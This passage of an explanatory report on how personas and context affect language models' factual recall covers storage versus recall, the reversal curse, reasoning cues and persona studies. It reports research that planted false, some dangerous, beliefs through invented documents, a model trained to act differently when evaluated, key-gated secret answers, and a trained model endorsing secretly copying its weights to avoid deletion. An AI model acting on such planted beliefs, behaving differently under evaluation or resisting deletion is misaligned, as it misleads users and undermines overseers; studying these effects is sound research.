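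The first copy's errors depended on where a fact had appeared in the biography. It gave the right birth date 79 per cent of the time but the right employer only 16 per cent. It had always read the employer after four other sentences about the person, but the question came without them. Zhang and colleagues found that its hidden states differed greatly between the full biographies and the questions. Most of this difference disappeared when they cut the earlier sentences from the biographies, so the length of the preceding text seems to have mattered more than the change from statement to question.

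Their paper has not been peer reviewed. The earlier sentences also described the same person, which makes them a more useful cue than a persona prompt would be. Even so, the result is a reason not to conclude too much from a neutral preamble. Researchers can examine the question more directly by patching hidden states between persona prompts, as a later case does.

### Stored and recalled facts in larger models

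The statement-only versions of most of the small models did poorly with the list wording. Pythia-1.4B recalled 4 per cent of the capitals and Llama-3.2-1B recalled 5 per cent, but Qwen2.5-1.5B recalled 60 per cent. Jang and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on what a model learned about a request form in pretraining. A large chatbot has been trained on enormous numbers of questions, lists and dialogues, so it is more like the five-form model.

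Calderon and colleagues used their test to measure how many of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia each of 13 models had stored and could reliably recall. The models included several large commercial ones. Each model answered four ordinary questions about each fact, eight times per question. Two of the questions followed the order of the source and two reversed it. The percentages in the table are of all 2,150 facts.

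| Model | Stored | Stored but not recalled directly | Stored but not recalled even with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1 | 25.8 | 10.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97.2 | 24.0 | 11.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.5 | 31.1 | 18.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 91.1 | 46.1 | 26.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.1 | 35.5 | 17.6 |
| GPT-5 | 95.3 | 33.7 | 12.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 82.8 | 39.3 | 19.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 95.6 | 29.9 | 19.6 |
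| GPT-4.1-mini | 83.8 | 42.7 | 28.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4 | 40.2 | 31.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 63.8 | 40.2 | 32.8 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 42.9 | 32.5 | 28.9 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 14.3 | 13.5 | 13.0 |

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, which Calderon and colleagues treat as frontier models, had stored 98 and 95 per cent of the facts respectively. Without reasoning first, they failed to recall 26 and 34 per cent of the facts despite having stored them. With reasoning, those figures fell to 11 and 12 per cent. The study came out in February 2026, and the figures may differ for the newer models Google and OpenAI have released since.

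Increasing model size improved storage more than recall. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share of facts stored rose from 14 to 76 per cent, and the share stored but not directly recalled rose from 14 to 40 per cent. When a small model answers wrongly, the fact is usually missing from its weights, whereas the best models in the table more often have the fact but fail to retrieve it.

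The definitions account for some of the gap. A fact counts as stored if a model passes either of two tests, but as known only if it answers all four questions about the fact correctly. Suppose a model had a 93 per cent chance of passing any one test or question, independently of the others. It would pass at least one of the two tests 99.5 per cent of the time but all four questions only 75 per cent of the time, which would look like a serious recall problem. The storage tests also supply about a hundred words of helpful context. The 26 to 34 per cent are therefore facts that a model cannot recall reliably, though it may well answer some of the four questions about them.

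The failures were more common for obscure facts. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least-visited fifth of their Wikipedia pages with facts from the most-visited fifth. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5 per cent of the obscure facts and 99.5 per cent of the popular ones, a gap of 5 points. It directly recalled 63.3 per cent of the obscure facts it had stored and 84.6 per cent of the popular ones, a gap of 21 points. Popular facts probably appear in more varied texts, so the larger gap in recall fits the finding that people recall more after studying in two rooms than in one.

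Calderon and colleagues wrote each question once in language close to Wikipedia's and once as a user might casually ask it, and the wording made no significant difference. This held in all 104 comparisons, across all the models and with reasoning on and off, after a correction for the number of tests.

This is consistent with the experiment with capitals. Both versions were ordinary questions, a form these models have been trained on extensively, whereas the statement-only model was tested in a form that its training on the facts had not prepared it for. The comparisons measured overall success, so they would miss a wording that helped with some facts and hurt equally with others. Still, they suggest that a large assistant's recall is fairly robust to casual rewording, and that a fair test of personas should focus most on obscure facts and reversed questions.

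### Asking in the opposite direction

A model that has learned a relation in one direction often cannot recall it in the other, a failure that Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) named in *The Reversal Curse*. They fine-tuned GPT-3 and Llama-1 on invented statements such as "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*", and the models then failed to answer who composed *Abyssal Melodies*. GPT-4 showed a similar asymmetry with real people. It could name a celebrity's parent 79 per cent of the time, but the celebrity from the parent only 33 per cent.

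The effect was milder in the newer models that Calderon and colleagues tested. Of the facts it had stored, GPT-5 directly recalled 82.9 per cent when the question followed the order of the source and 74 per cent when the question reversed it. The disadvantage disappeared in multiple-choice tests, where nine of the 13 models did better on the reversed questions. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the association in both directions and struggle only to recall it in reverse.

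In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) found evidence for another explanation, that models store the two directions separately. They taught models facts of the form "A > B" and tested them on "B <", where the answer is A. Most training facts appeared in both directions, so the models could learn that the relation was reversible, but the test facts appeared in only one. After ordinary next-word training, accuracy on the reversed facts was near zero. Some models did much better when they were trained to fill in randomly placed gaps in the text. Their accuracy fell back to zero when the gaps never hid A, which suggests that the models could produce A from B only if training had required them to predict A.

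Coda-Forno and colleagues also compared the hidden states for the two directions of the same fact and found them far apart. Given the step from one hidden state to another, a simple classifier could not tell whether it led from a fact to its reverse or to certain other facts. The classifier detects only linear patterns, so it could have missed a more complicated link between the directions.

If this explanation is right, some reversed questions fail because the model never stored an entry that starts from B. The multiple-choice results do not rule this out, because a model choosing among four bands could answer by checking each name in the forward direction, from Oasis to the Boardwalk. But Wikipedia facts often appear elsewhere in the opposite order, so a large model may have stored many of them in both directions. The reversal curse probably involves both facts that a model never stored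 in the required direction and facts that it stored but could not retrieve.

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, raised the success of a model with a billion weights on reversed questions from near zero to 50 per cent by changing its training data. This failure therefore does not seem to be a fixed limit of models that predict the next word.

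### Reasoning as a source of cues

Many current models can write out reasoning before they answer, which can help even when a question needs only one fact. In the study by Calderon and colleagues, models trained to reason in this way recovered 40 to 65 per cent of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly. They recovered fewer than 20 per cent of the facts they had not stored, so reasoning seems mainly to have helped them retrieve what was already in the weights. It helped most where direct recall was weakest, and it narrowed GPT-5's gap between forward and reversed questions from 9 points to 2.

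Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash to find the reason. They replaced the model's reasoning with the phrase "Let me think." repeated to the same length before it answered. Compared with no reasoning, accuracy rose from 20.6 to 26.2 per cent on one set of questions and from 45.7 to 55.4 per cent on another. A single "Let me think." helped less, so the model was apparently using the extra text for further computation, even though the words contained no information about the question.

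Real reasoning helped more than filler. Gekhman and colleagues collected the related facts that the model had mentioned while reasoning, removed any that gave the answer away, and gave the model the rest with reasoning switched off. This short list, in effect a set of cues the model had written for itself, restored most of the benefit of reasoning. For the Boardwalk question, such a list might mention Manchester and the bands that played there in the early 1990s. However, invented facts in the reasoning made a wrong final answer more likely.

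Models may not yet recall the facts they know as well as they could. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that adding "think step-by-step" to the prompt raised GPT-OSS-20B's recall by a little over one percentage point on two sets of factual questions.

A persona can also affect recall through the model's reasoning. A model playing the mill owner might reason about looms and cotton prices before it answers, and those would be poor cues for recalling a band from Manchester, even if the question were worded identically for every persona. A comparison of personas should therefore include a condition with reasoning switched off. If the personas differ only when reasoning is on, the difference probably comes from what the model writes before it answers.

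## Facts taught to one model and asked for under different names

When a system prompt begins "You are Claude", the model may have learned things about the character with that name, including what the character doesn't know. *To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?*, a research note posted on the forum LessWrong in 2026, describes experiments in which researchers taught new information to Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion weights from the Chinese company Alibaba, and then asked for it under several system prompts. Some of the prompts told the model that it was Qwen, and one told it that it was Claude.

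### Predicting a character or being one

A model can learn about a character from descriptions alone. Separately from their work on the reversal curse that year, Berglund and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on many versions of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. According to Marks and colleagues, the model then answered in German when told to respond as Pangolin, although it had not been trained on any examples of Pangolin doing so.

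Marks and colleagues explain this with their persona selection model, in which training selects the assistant from the many characters a model can simulate. Anything the model learns about the assistant, from example conversations or plain description, can then affect how it plays the part. They also cite an experiment in which Hua and colleagues (2025) trained Llama Nemotron on documents that described it as adding type hints (notes on what kind of data a piece of code handles) only when it was being evaluated. The model then added them when it was told, or could infer, that it was being evaluated.

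Descriptions of a character might affect the facts a model gives in the same way. If a model reads that Qwen is wrong about something, it might give the wrong answer when it is called Qwen, even though it has learned the right one. The Qwen researchers compare two hypotheses. Under the "predictor" hypothesis, the model works out what the named character would say, including any mistakes, and says it. Under the "just-persona" hypothesis, there is no predictor separate from the character. The model pursues the things Qwen cares about, such as being honest and not harming people, and uses all the information it has learned to do so.

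They illustrate the difference with an untested example about chlorine gas. Suppose a model learns that chlorine is harmful to breathe but that Qwen believes it is safe. A predictor would call the gas safe when its system prompt names it Qwen, and harmful when the prompt names it Claude. A model that is the Qwen persona would call it harmful under both names, because it knows the truth and does not want to hurt the user. The Claude prompt is a control for whether training convinced the model that chlorine is safe, in which case it would give the wrong answer under every name.

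The same two possibilities apply to Clio, the museum guide. If the model had learned that Clio has never heard of Oasis, a predictor would leave the band out of its answer about the Boardwalk, while a model of the other kind would name the band because a guide wants to help visitors.

### Teaching a model with invented documents

The researchers taught the model by synthetic document fine-tuning, further training on invented documents that present a chosen claim as fact. An experimenter writes a summary of the claim and the circumstances around it. A language model then turns the summary into thousands of different documents, such as news reports, textbook passages and forum posts. The experimenter fine-tunes the target model to predict their text, much as in pretraining. The target model is never trained on a sample conversation in which an assistant states the claim.

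For each claim, the Qwen researchers trained the model once on about 20,000 documents averaging 1,000 tokens each, using a procedure adapted from Slocum and colleagues (2025). The variety of the documents should help with the problem in the experiment on fictional capitals, where a model that had read each fact in only one wording often could not recall it when asked in another.

The researchers also mixed in two ordinary web documents for every invented one. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) shows that training on a narrow topic, including on synthetic documents, changes a model's hidden states in ways that reveal the topic, and that mixing in pretraining text mostly removes these traces. Without the ordinary text, a model might be more inclined to bring up the taught claim under any persona.

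After training, the researchers tested the model with four system prompts and with no system prompt. One prompt said "You are Qwen3", and another said "You are Claude". The third was a long description of Qwen in the style of a commercial system prompt. The fourth told the model to think hard about what Qwen3 would do and then do it.

### Events that Qwen should not know about

In the test closest to recall, the researchers taught the model about real events after its knowledge cutoff, the date its training data ends. These included Mark Carney's victory in the Canadian election of April 2025 and the Philadelphia Eagles' win in that year's Super Bowl. They also taught it what a knowledge cutoff is and, correctly, that Qwen3's was October 2024. A model that predicts what Qwen would say should therefore decline to answer questions about these events when responding as Qwen, but not when responding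 as Claude.

This table shows how often the model refused to answer after the training:

| System prompt | Refusals |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| "You are Claude" | 2% |
| "You are Qwen3" | 5% |
| Long description of Qwen | 6% |
| Role-play Qwen3 | 17% |

Before the model learned about the events in training, it refused between 36 and 56 per cent of the time, depending on the prompt.

The order of the results fits the predictor hypothesis, but the differences are small. Under the name Qwen, the model attempted 95 per cent of questions about events Qwen supposedly could not know about. Even when told to imitate Qwen as well as it could, it refused only about one question in six. The researchers say that if the model is predicting a character, the character seems to know everything the model knows.

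Some of the smaller differences may have little to do with prediction. The long prompt gives Qwen's knowledge cutoff as 15 January 2025 and includes an instruction to acknowledge this limit when asked about later events. Ten of the eleven listed events happened after that date, so the model may have refused some questions because of this instruction. The gap between 2 per cent as Claude and 5 per cent as Qwen could also be partly chance. If there had been 300 independent answers under each prompt, the 95 per cent margin of error on that gap would be about 3 points, as large as the gap. With only eleven events, the true margin would be wider.

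These results don't show that the model lost facts when its name changed. It had learned that Qwen's knowledge stops in 2024, which gave it a reason not to answer as Qwen. When it refused for that reason, it had the information available but did not state it, as in the mill owner's reply about the Boardwalk. The grader, another language model, also counted all refusals, including those that did not mention a cutoff, such as "I'm sorry, I can't help with that."

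Retrieval could still have played a part. The high refusal rates before training suggest that the model often refuses when it doesn't know something. If the name Qwen made an event harder to retrieve, the model might refuse more often for that reason. To tell whether failed retrieval caused a refusal, an experimenter would need to count correct answers as well as refusals, and follow each refusal with a request to guess or choose from a list.

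A refusal rate of zero doesn't mean that the model recalled every event, since some of its answers may be wrong. In another test, the researchers taught the model one new fact and asked about others they had not taught. It answered these more confidently than before but no more accurately. Some of the drop in refusals after training may therefore reflect greater willingness to answer rather than better knowledge.

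### Mistakes attributed to Qwen

The researchers also tested the predictor hypothesis with false beliefs. They trained the model on documents that described a mistake Qwen makes and clearly labelled it as a mistake. One set described Qwen as wrongly believing that pyruvate dehydrogenase, an enzyme that helps cells release energy, can work without lipoic acid. The researchers then asked eight questions about Qwen's supposed error and eight about the enzyme itself, repeating each question four times under every system prompt. A language model scored each reply from 1 to 10 on how far it showed the belief in question.

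Under all five prompts, the model reported that Qwen makes this mistake. But it made the mistake itself more often under the prompts that named it Qwen, and most often when told to role-play Qwen. In one reply as Qwen, it invented "recent research" to explain how the enzyme works without lipoic acid. As Claude, it answered the same question correctly and explained what lipoic acid does. The researchers chose these two replies because they were extreme, so they don't show the usual size of the difference.

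The model could give the right answer as Claude, so the answer was still in its weights. When it answered wrongly under the other name, it either failed to retrieve the right answer or retrieved it but didn't say it.

The researchers tried nine false beliefs in all, five of them harmless and four that could lead a user into danger:

| Subject of Qwen's supposed mistake | Harmful to believe? | Result |
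|---|---|---|
| Lipoic acid | No | Model made the mistake more often as Qwen |
| Metal in the enzyme carbonic anhydrase | No | Same |
| Carnitine, another biochemical | No | Same |
| Seeing the Great Wall of China from space | No | Model made the mistake about equally as Qwen and as Claude |
| Haemoglobin | No | Little adoption as Qwen |
| Conditions in which toxic nickel carbonyl forms | Yes | Less adoption as Qwen than for lipoic acid |
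| Diethyl ether | Yes | Little adoption as Qwen |
| Hydrofluoric acid | Yes | Little adoption as Qwen |
| Eating Tide Pods (laundry capsules) | Yes | Very little, except when told to role-play Qwen |

The Great Wall result is easy to explain because the claim is a popular misconception that must have appeared under many names in the model's pretraining data. The haemoglobin result has no such explanation, and it means training barely instilled one of the five harmless beliefs.

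The model adopted harmful false beliefs less strongly than harmless ones. This is evidence against it being a pure predictor, which would reproduce both kinds of error equally readily. The researchers think the model behaves more like something with values of its own. They thought lower plausibility was unlikely to explain the result, because earlier work had found that plausibility usually made little difference. A reader on the forum suggested instead that training against false or dangerous statements could suppress certain answers after the model has predicted what the character would say. This would produce the same pattern even if the model were not the Qwen persona in any deeper sense. Four harmful claims are also too few to rule out differences between the topics.

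The protection was also incomplete. Nickel carbonyl gas forms at room temperature and is acutely toxic, but in another reply, chosen as an extreme case, the model answering as Qwen wrote that the gas does not readily form under ordinary laboratory conditions and that a standard fume hood is adequate.

Letting the model reason before it answered also slowed the adoption of false beliefs. Without reasoning, the prompts naming Qwen produced a false belief within 500 steps of training, but with reasoning it took more than 3,000 steps to reach the same score. Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning helped models retrieve stored facts, and here it may have helped the model recall the correct fact before it answered in character.

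### The same documents in the context window

The researchers also put the documents in the context window instead of training the model on them. They pasted up to 30,000 tokens into the first message of a conversation, added an unrelated question about the documents, and then asked about the enzyme. The model again reported that Qwen makes the mistake, but did not make it itself under any prompt.

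One possible reason is that safety training has taught the model not to adopt odd behaviour just because a user's message describes it. The researchers also admit that the set-up was crude, since users rarely paste in a pile of documents about a chatbot's errors and then ask about one of them. The pasted text was also less than one six-hundredth as long as the text the model read in training. A simpler explanation may be that the model can read that the belief is false when it answers with the documents in its context window. After training, it has to retrieve that correction from its weights, and it may retrieve only the link between Qwen and the false claim.

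Text in the context window can change a persona in other circumstances. In *In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, Berczi, Kim and colleagues gave Llama 3.3 70B harmless biographical facts about Adolf Hitler as questions and answers. After about ten of them, the model began to identify itself as Hitler, and its score for good behaviour on unrelated questions fell from about 92 to 53. Those facts suggested who was speaking, whereas the documents about Qwen described a character's error and corrected it. The null result with Qwen therefore applies to one kind of text and is weak evidence about whether a context window can change what a persona will say.

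### A name as an instruction or a cue

The researchers call their overall result negative. They had thought the model might take on Qwen's supposed beliefs much more strongly than it did, and they conclude that the model is mostly well described as simply being the Qwen persona. They also think it very plausible that the effects they did find came from following instructions. "You are Qwen3" may act as a request to behave as Qwen would, much like the prompt that openly asks for role-play. Companies train models to take on such personas. For example, Anthropic's constitution for Claude allows a business to give Claude a different name and personality.

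The results without a system prompt support this reading. In that condition, Qwen3-32B behaved much as it did when called Claude. The model is Qwen by default, so if it were always predicting its own character, it should have shown the false beliefs even without a prompt. The effect seems to depend on having the name in the context window.

To test the idea, the researchers propose a method called context distillation. They would give the model a persona through a system prompt, collect its answers to questions about itself, and fine-tune it on those answers. They would then remove the prompt and ask about the false beliefs. If the model still made the mistakes, it could not be obeying an instruction in its context window.

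A name could also work as a retrieval cue. The word "Qwen" appeared next to the false claim throughout the training documents, so seeing it again might make the model more likely to repeat the claim, just as the museum text in the invented example made a rival band more likely than Oasis. One test would be to mention Qwen without giving the model that name. For instance, a user could say that a colleague works on Qwen before asking about the enzyme. If wrong answers increased, that would suggest the word itself is the cue.

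The cause may not matter much to a company that wants to predict how its assistant will behave, because real assistants often have a long system prompt like the one in the experiment. It matters more for understanding what the model can recall. A model that is following an instruction to act like Qwen, or predicting Qwen's reply, may have the correct fact available but leave it out of its answer. If the name cues the false claim instead, the correct fact may be harder to retrieve.

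### Stating a belief without acting on it

A model can also state something it has learned when asked, yet behave in other situations as though it had not learned it. In a separate experiment, a researcher trained Qwen3-32B on 6,903 invented documents about a fictional 2027 report, which concluded that the most advanced language models count as moral persons whose interests people ought to consider. After training, the model supported this conclusion when asked directly and on several less direct tests.

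The researcher then tested whether the training had affected the model's behaviour. In 50 short questions about an AI that had taken money from its user, the share of answers that sympathised with the AI rose from almost nothing to 38 per cent. In a long conversation about the welfare of AI systems, the trained model argued for its own moral status and endorsed secretly copying its weights to avoid deletion. But in five workplace scenarios, which included shutting down an AI system and dividing resources between a human and an AI, it behaved much like the untrained model.

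The researcher suggests that the model may need a cue to retrieve the belief. In ordinary conversation it rarely mentioned the report without a reminder such as the year 2027 or the phrase "long-horizon", which the documents used to describe the models in question. Most of the workplace scenarios contained no such reminder. But the model could have retrieved the belief without connecting it to the scenario. Or the belief might not have changed what it did, since someone can think that AI systems have interests and still carry out a shutdown. An experimenter could test whether retrieval was the problem by adding the year 2027 to the workplace scenarios, because a reminder should change the model's behaviour only if it was.

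This matters for persona tests because most of them use direct questions. Even if Clio and the plain assistant can both state a museum's fire rules when a visitor asks, one of them might not apply the rules when someone describes smoke in a gallery.

### Answers tied to a key or a role

In the Qwen experiments, the prompts changed the answers only moderately. Developers can produce a much larger difference by training a model to give some information in one context and refuse it in others. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) did this in *SUDOLM* with a secret key of ten random tokens in the system prompt.

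The researchers used a set of 200 invented authors, with 20 questions and answers about each. They first fine-tuned three models on all of the authors, so that the facts were in the weights. Then they chose 20 authors whose details would be secret. For each question about these authors, they trained the models to prefer the real answer over a refusal if the key was present, and the refusal if it was not. Questions about the other authors needed no key.

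The first three results columns below show the overlap between the models' answers and the correct ones, from 0 to 1. The last column is an estimate of how many of 400 secret questions each model answered without the key, calculated from the percentages Liu and colleagues published.

| Model | Before learning | After learning | With key | Answered without key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.28 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 69 (17%) |
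| Llama 2 13B | 0.32 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 5 (1%) |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.32 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 43 (11%) |

The models reproduced the secret facts about as well as before the restriction when given the key, but refused most of the same questions without it. Random incorrect keys of 5, 10 or 20 tokens didn't help.

The models had learned the facts about these authors without the key, and the later training taught them when to refuse. The context therefore controlled whether the models stated facts they had stored, though an observer who saw only the answers might conclude that they remembered these authors only when the key was present. Liu and colleagues did not examine the hidden states, so it is unknown whether a refusing model retrieves the author's details without stating them or never retrieves them.

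A random key is an unusually clear signal because it never appears in normal text. *Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations* (Almheiri, Kongrat and colleagues, 2025) uses ordinary job titles instead. The role belongs to the person asking, so if a chief executive and a researcher ask a company's model the same question, it might answer only the chief executive.

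Researchers invented organisations with 20 roles and fine-tuned models on questions with a role written in front. Each question appeared with two roles that were allowed the answer and two that should be refused it. The researchers then tested the models on new and reworded questions. Llama 3.1 8B, one of the two best models at writing full replies for the invented company data, correctly chose whether to answer or refuse 85 per cent of the time. It wrongly refused 5 per cent of the permitted requests and answered 31 per cent of those it should have refused. The 31 per cent figure varied widely between training runs and types of organisation.

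Most of the errors came from roles that looked plausible. The same model refused 95 per cent of requests from people with no role in the organisation, but only 69 per cent of requests from real roles without permission. When the role was garbled, for example "1..2" instead of "1.2", it refused 51 per cent.

Job titles resemble the names and descriptions in a persona prompt more than random keys do, and facts leaked more between job titles than between random keys. The two studies differ in too many other ways to show that the resemblance was the reason. Still, a company that wants to stop its museum guide from discussing something its plain assistant can discuss should not rely on giving the guide a different name.

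None of these experiments measures a context effect, because none uses the crossed design from the chapter on divers. Liu and colleagues taught the model about their authors without a key, and the Qwen researchers did not put a persona's system prompt before their training documents. A crossed version of the Qwen experiment, with Qwen and Claude as the two personas, would have to avoid suggesting that either character doesn't know the facts taught under the other's name. Otherwise, the model might refuse to give answers that it could retrieve.

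## Expert personas and accuracy on knowledge questions

A chatbot learns most of its facts in pretraining, not under any one persona. People often add an expert identity to the prompt, such as "You are an experienced cardiologist", hoping for better answers. The identity can't add facts to the weights, but it might make the stored facts easier or harder to retrieve.

Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026) reported in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* that expert personas make it harder for models to retrieve facts. Other researchers have found little harm or even a benefit, so the test methods matter.

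### Twelve personas and 14,042 questions

Hu and colleagues tested six open models, five of which have 7 or 8 billion weights. They used twelve personas, eight of them experts in fields such as mathematics, coding and the humanities. The other four were behavioral roles, such as a critic or a safety monitor. Each persona prompt came in three lengths, ranging from a single sentence such as "You are a mathematician" to about 150 tokens.

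The knowledge test was MMLU, a standard set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. The model read the persona prompt, five worked examples and then a question with four options. The researchers counted the letter (A, B, C or D) to which the model gave the highest probability as its choice. This tests recognition, and because the model did not write an answer, it had no room to reason or refuse.

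Accuracy was 71.6 per cent without a persona, 68.0 per cent with the shortest expert prompts and 66.3 per cent with the longest. With the shortest prompts, the model got about 500 fewer questions right on net. Some right answers are lucky guesses, so the loss of usable knowledge is probably a little larger. If a model knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses the rest from four options, it scores *k* + (1 − *k*)/4, which makes *k* about 62 per cent without a persona and 57 per cent with the shortest prompts. The model did not learn the facts under either condition, so this is a general drop under a persona rather than a context effect.

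The loss differed greatly between models. In this table, the matched persona is the one Hu and colleagues assigned to each group of subjects.

| Model | No persona | Matched persona | Average of all 12 personas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.7% | 69.0% | 66.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 59.8% | 58.4% | 58.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.4% | 46.3% | 49.1% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 53.1% | 50.5% | 49.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 52.6% | 34.4% | 35.1% |

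The scores by subject group make the result harder to interpret. Qwen2.5-7B scored exactly the same with an expert persona as without one in science and the humanities. Its whole loss came from the social sciences and miscellaneous subjects, for which Hu and colleagues had no expert persona and used a "helpful assistant" persona instead. This does not fit their statement that expert personas did worse in all four groups, and they do not explain the difference.

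Llama-3.1-8B scored 21.8 per cent in the social sciences with the same stand-in persona. Blind guessing would give about 25 per cent, so failed recall alone does not explain the score well. The prompt may have made the model favour one answer letter regardless of the question. Removing the default system prompt may also account for part of the drop, since replacing it with an empty one cut Llama's overall score from 68.4 to 64.0 per cent.

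Personas did help with some other tasks. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 open-ended tasks that a language model marks out of 10, long expert prompts raised scores for writing, role-play and reasoning, as well as for extracting information from text (by 0.65 points) and explaining science (by 0.60). Scores fell by 0.65 for coding, 0.20 for the humanities and 0.10 for mathematics. Each category has only ten tasks, so the smaller changes could be chance. The safety monitor persona had a clearer effect, raising a model's refusals from 42 to 56 out of 79 attempts to trick it into harmful answers.

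Hu and colleagues used these results to build PRISM, a method that trains a model to imitate its own best persona answers and adds a switch that controls when to use this training. The switch sent about 94 per cent of MMLU questions to the unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, whose score stayed at 71.7 per cent. PRISM protects accuracy mainly by leaving the persona out, so it doesn't show that a model can recall facts equally well with a persona.

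### Does following a role compete with recall?

Hu and colleagues suggest that a persona prompt may put the model into an instruction-following mode that interferes with recalling facts. This fits their findings that longer persona prompts reduced accuracy more, and that Llama, which they consider the most heavily trained to obey system prompts, lost far more accuracy than Mistral.

But a longer prompt also puts more irrelevant text before the question, which could lower accuracy even without any competition. The division between tasks that need recall and tasks that need instruction following is also doubtful. Hu and colleagues classed explaining science as instruction following, where scores rose, and the humanities as recall, where they fell. Both need facts, so the division may have been drawn partly to fit the results it is meant to explain.

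An experimenter could test whether following instructions competes with recall by putting different texts of equal length before the same questions: a persona, a set of formatting rules with no persona, and a paragraph about the weather with no instructions. If the two compete, the persona and the rules should lower accuracy, and the weather paragraph should not. Changing the order of the answer options would show whether the persona had only biased the model toward a particular letter.

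Activation patching, the method used in the experiment on fictional capitals, could then show where the error arises. If patching in a hidden state from a different question, asked without the persona, restored the right answer, the persona had blocked retrieval of a fact that was still in the weights. An expert has no reason to hide an answer, so deliberate withholding is a less likely explanation here than it was for the mill owner.

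### Studies that found little harm

In an earlier study, *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023) asked open models 2,410 MMLU questions under 162 roles, from lawyer and physicist to grandmother and chatbot. No role made the models significantly more accurate than having no role. Most made no significant difference, and some reduced accuracy. Models were only 0.4 percentage points more accurate with a role from the same field as the question than with a role from another field. Qwen2.5-7B, one of the models that lost accuracy in the PRISM experiments, was not significantly affected by any of the 162 roles.

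The clearest disagreement comes from *Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025), which tested nine open models with up to 72 billion weights on 21,575 questions in 27 tasks covering facts, reasoning and mathematics. Expert personas improved accuracy or made no significant difference in 78 to 100 per cent of the tasks, depending on the model and the type of expert. Llama-3.1-70B did better in 37 per cent of tasks when its persona was an expert in the particular topic of each question, such as ancient history, but Gemma-2-27B did worse in 22 per cent of tasks when the expertise was very narrow.

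A count of significant results could miss a small general loss, because a task with 500 questions can easily be too small to detect a loss of 3 or 4 points. Luz de Araujo and colleagues also analysed all the tasks and models together, which makes small effects easier to detect. Expert personas matched to each question improved accuracy significantly if their field was fairly specific, but the gain from broader experts was too small to distinguish from zero.

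The choice of models cannot fully explain the disagreement, because this study and the PRISM study both included Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The prompts differed more. Luz de Araujo and colleagues used one-line personas closely matched to the task, whereas Hu and colleagues also used long descriptions and a stand-in for missing experts. Scoring also differed. In *Principled Personas*, a program extracted the answer from the model's written response, and Zheng and colleagues also asked most of their models to write the number of an option, whereas Hu and colleagues read the probabilities of the answer letters. A persona that disturbs those probabilities might do little harm when a model can work towards its answer in writing. This seems the most likely explanation, but confirming it would require scoring the same prompts both ways.

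### Uneducated personas, names and colours

Luz de Araujo and colleagues also gave the models personas with different levels of education, from "uneducated" to graduate level. On average, each step up the scale raised accuracy by 0.7 percentage points, or about 3.5 points over the whole scale. Accuracy followed the expected order in 51 to 88 per cent of tasks for the largest Llama and Gemma models, but mostly did not for the Qwen models and the smaller models. Models may score lower with an uneducated persona because they are feigning ignorance, not because they have difficulty retrieving facts.

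Feigned ignorance is a less convincing explanation for the effect of irrelevant details. Prompts such as "Your name is Fatima" or "Your favorite color is green" lowered accuracy on average, in one case by almost 30 points. The researchers also compared the worst of twelve names, or of six colours, with no persona, and found a significant drop in as many as 59 per cent of tasks for some models. That comparison exaggerates the harm, because one of twelve names will often score low by chance. The average drop isn't inflated in this way, so an operator who gives an assistant a new name, such as Clio, should not assume that its accuracy will stay the same.

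Telling the models that irrelevant details should not affect the quality of the answer reduced the problem in the largest models. It did not help the smaller ones, and their answers often became less accurate.

### Longer answers

Multiple-choice accuracy is a narrow measure of what a persona does. In *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026) took tasks, such as writing hospital guidelines as a cardiologist, from real conversations in which a user had assigned the chatbot a role. They gave each task to eight models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, with and without the role. A language model then checked both sets of answers against the same list of criteria.

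The score for correct statements about the subject rose in seven of the eight models, including by 4.5 points for GPT-5.4 and 9.1 for the largest Qwen3.5 model. It fell by 4.6 points in the eighth, Claude Sonnet 4.6. Scores for following strict instructions, such as avoiding commas or ending with a fixed phrase, fell by 17 to 30 points in every model.

These results fit poorly with Hu and colleagues' explanation, which would predict that personas improve instruction-following but reduce factual accuracy. A persona may interfere with following the other instructions in a prompt as much as it interferes with recall. But a judge's correctness score doesn't measure whether a model can recall a particular fact. A model writing as a cardiologist may include more of the technical points on the list because it is writing for a specialist, even though it could have recalled them all without the role.

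*When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found almost no change in accuracy on 1,140 open questions in a smaller test with the older GPT-4o mini. A judge gave the answers 4.05 out of 5 both without a role and with a simple expert role, and about 4.0 with more detailed roles. The detailed roles raised the score for depth of expertise from 3.6 to 3.9 but lowered the score for clarity from 4.9 to about 4.5, so the overall averages were almost equal even though the answers had changed.

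### Personas that fade in long conversations

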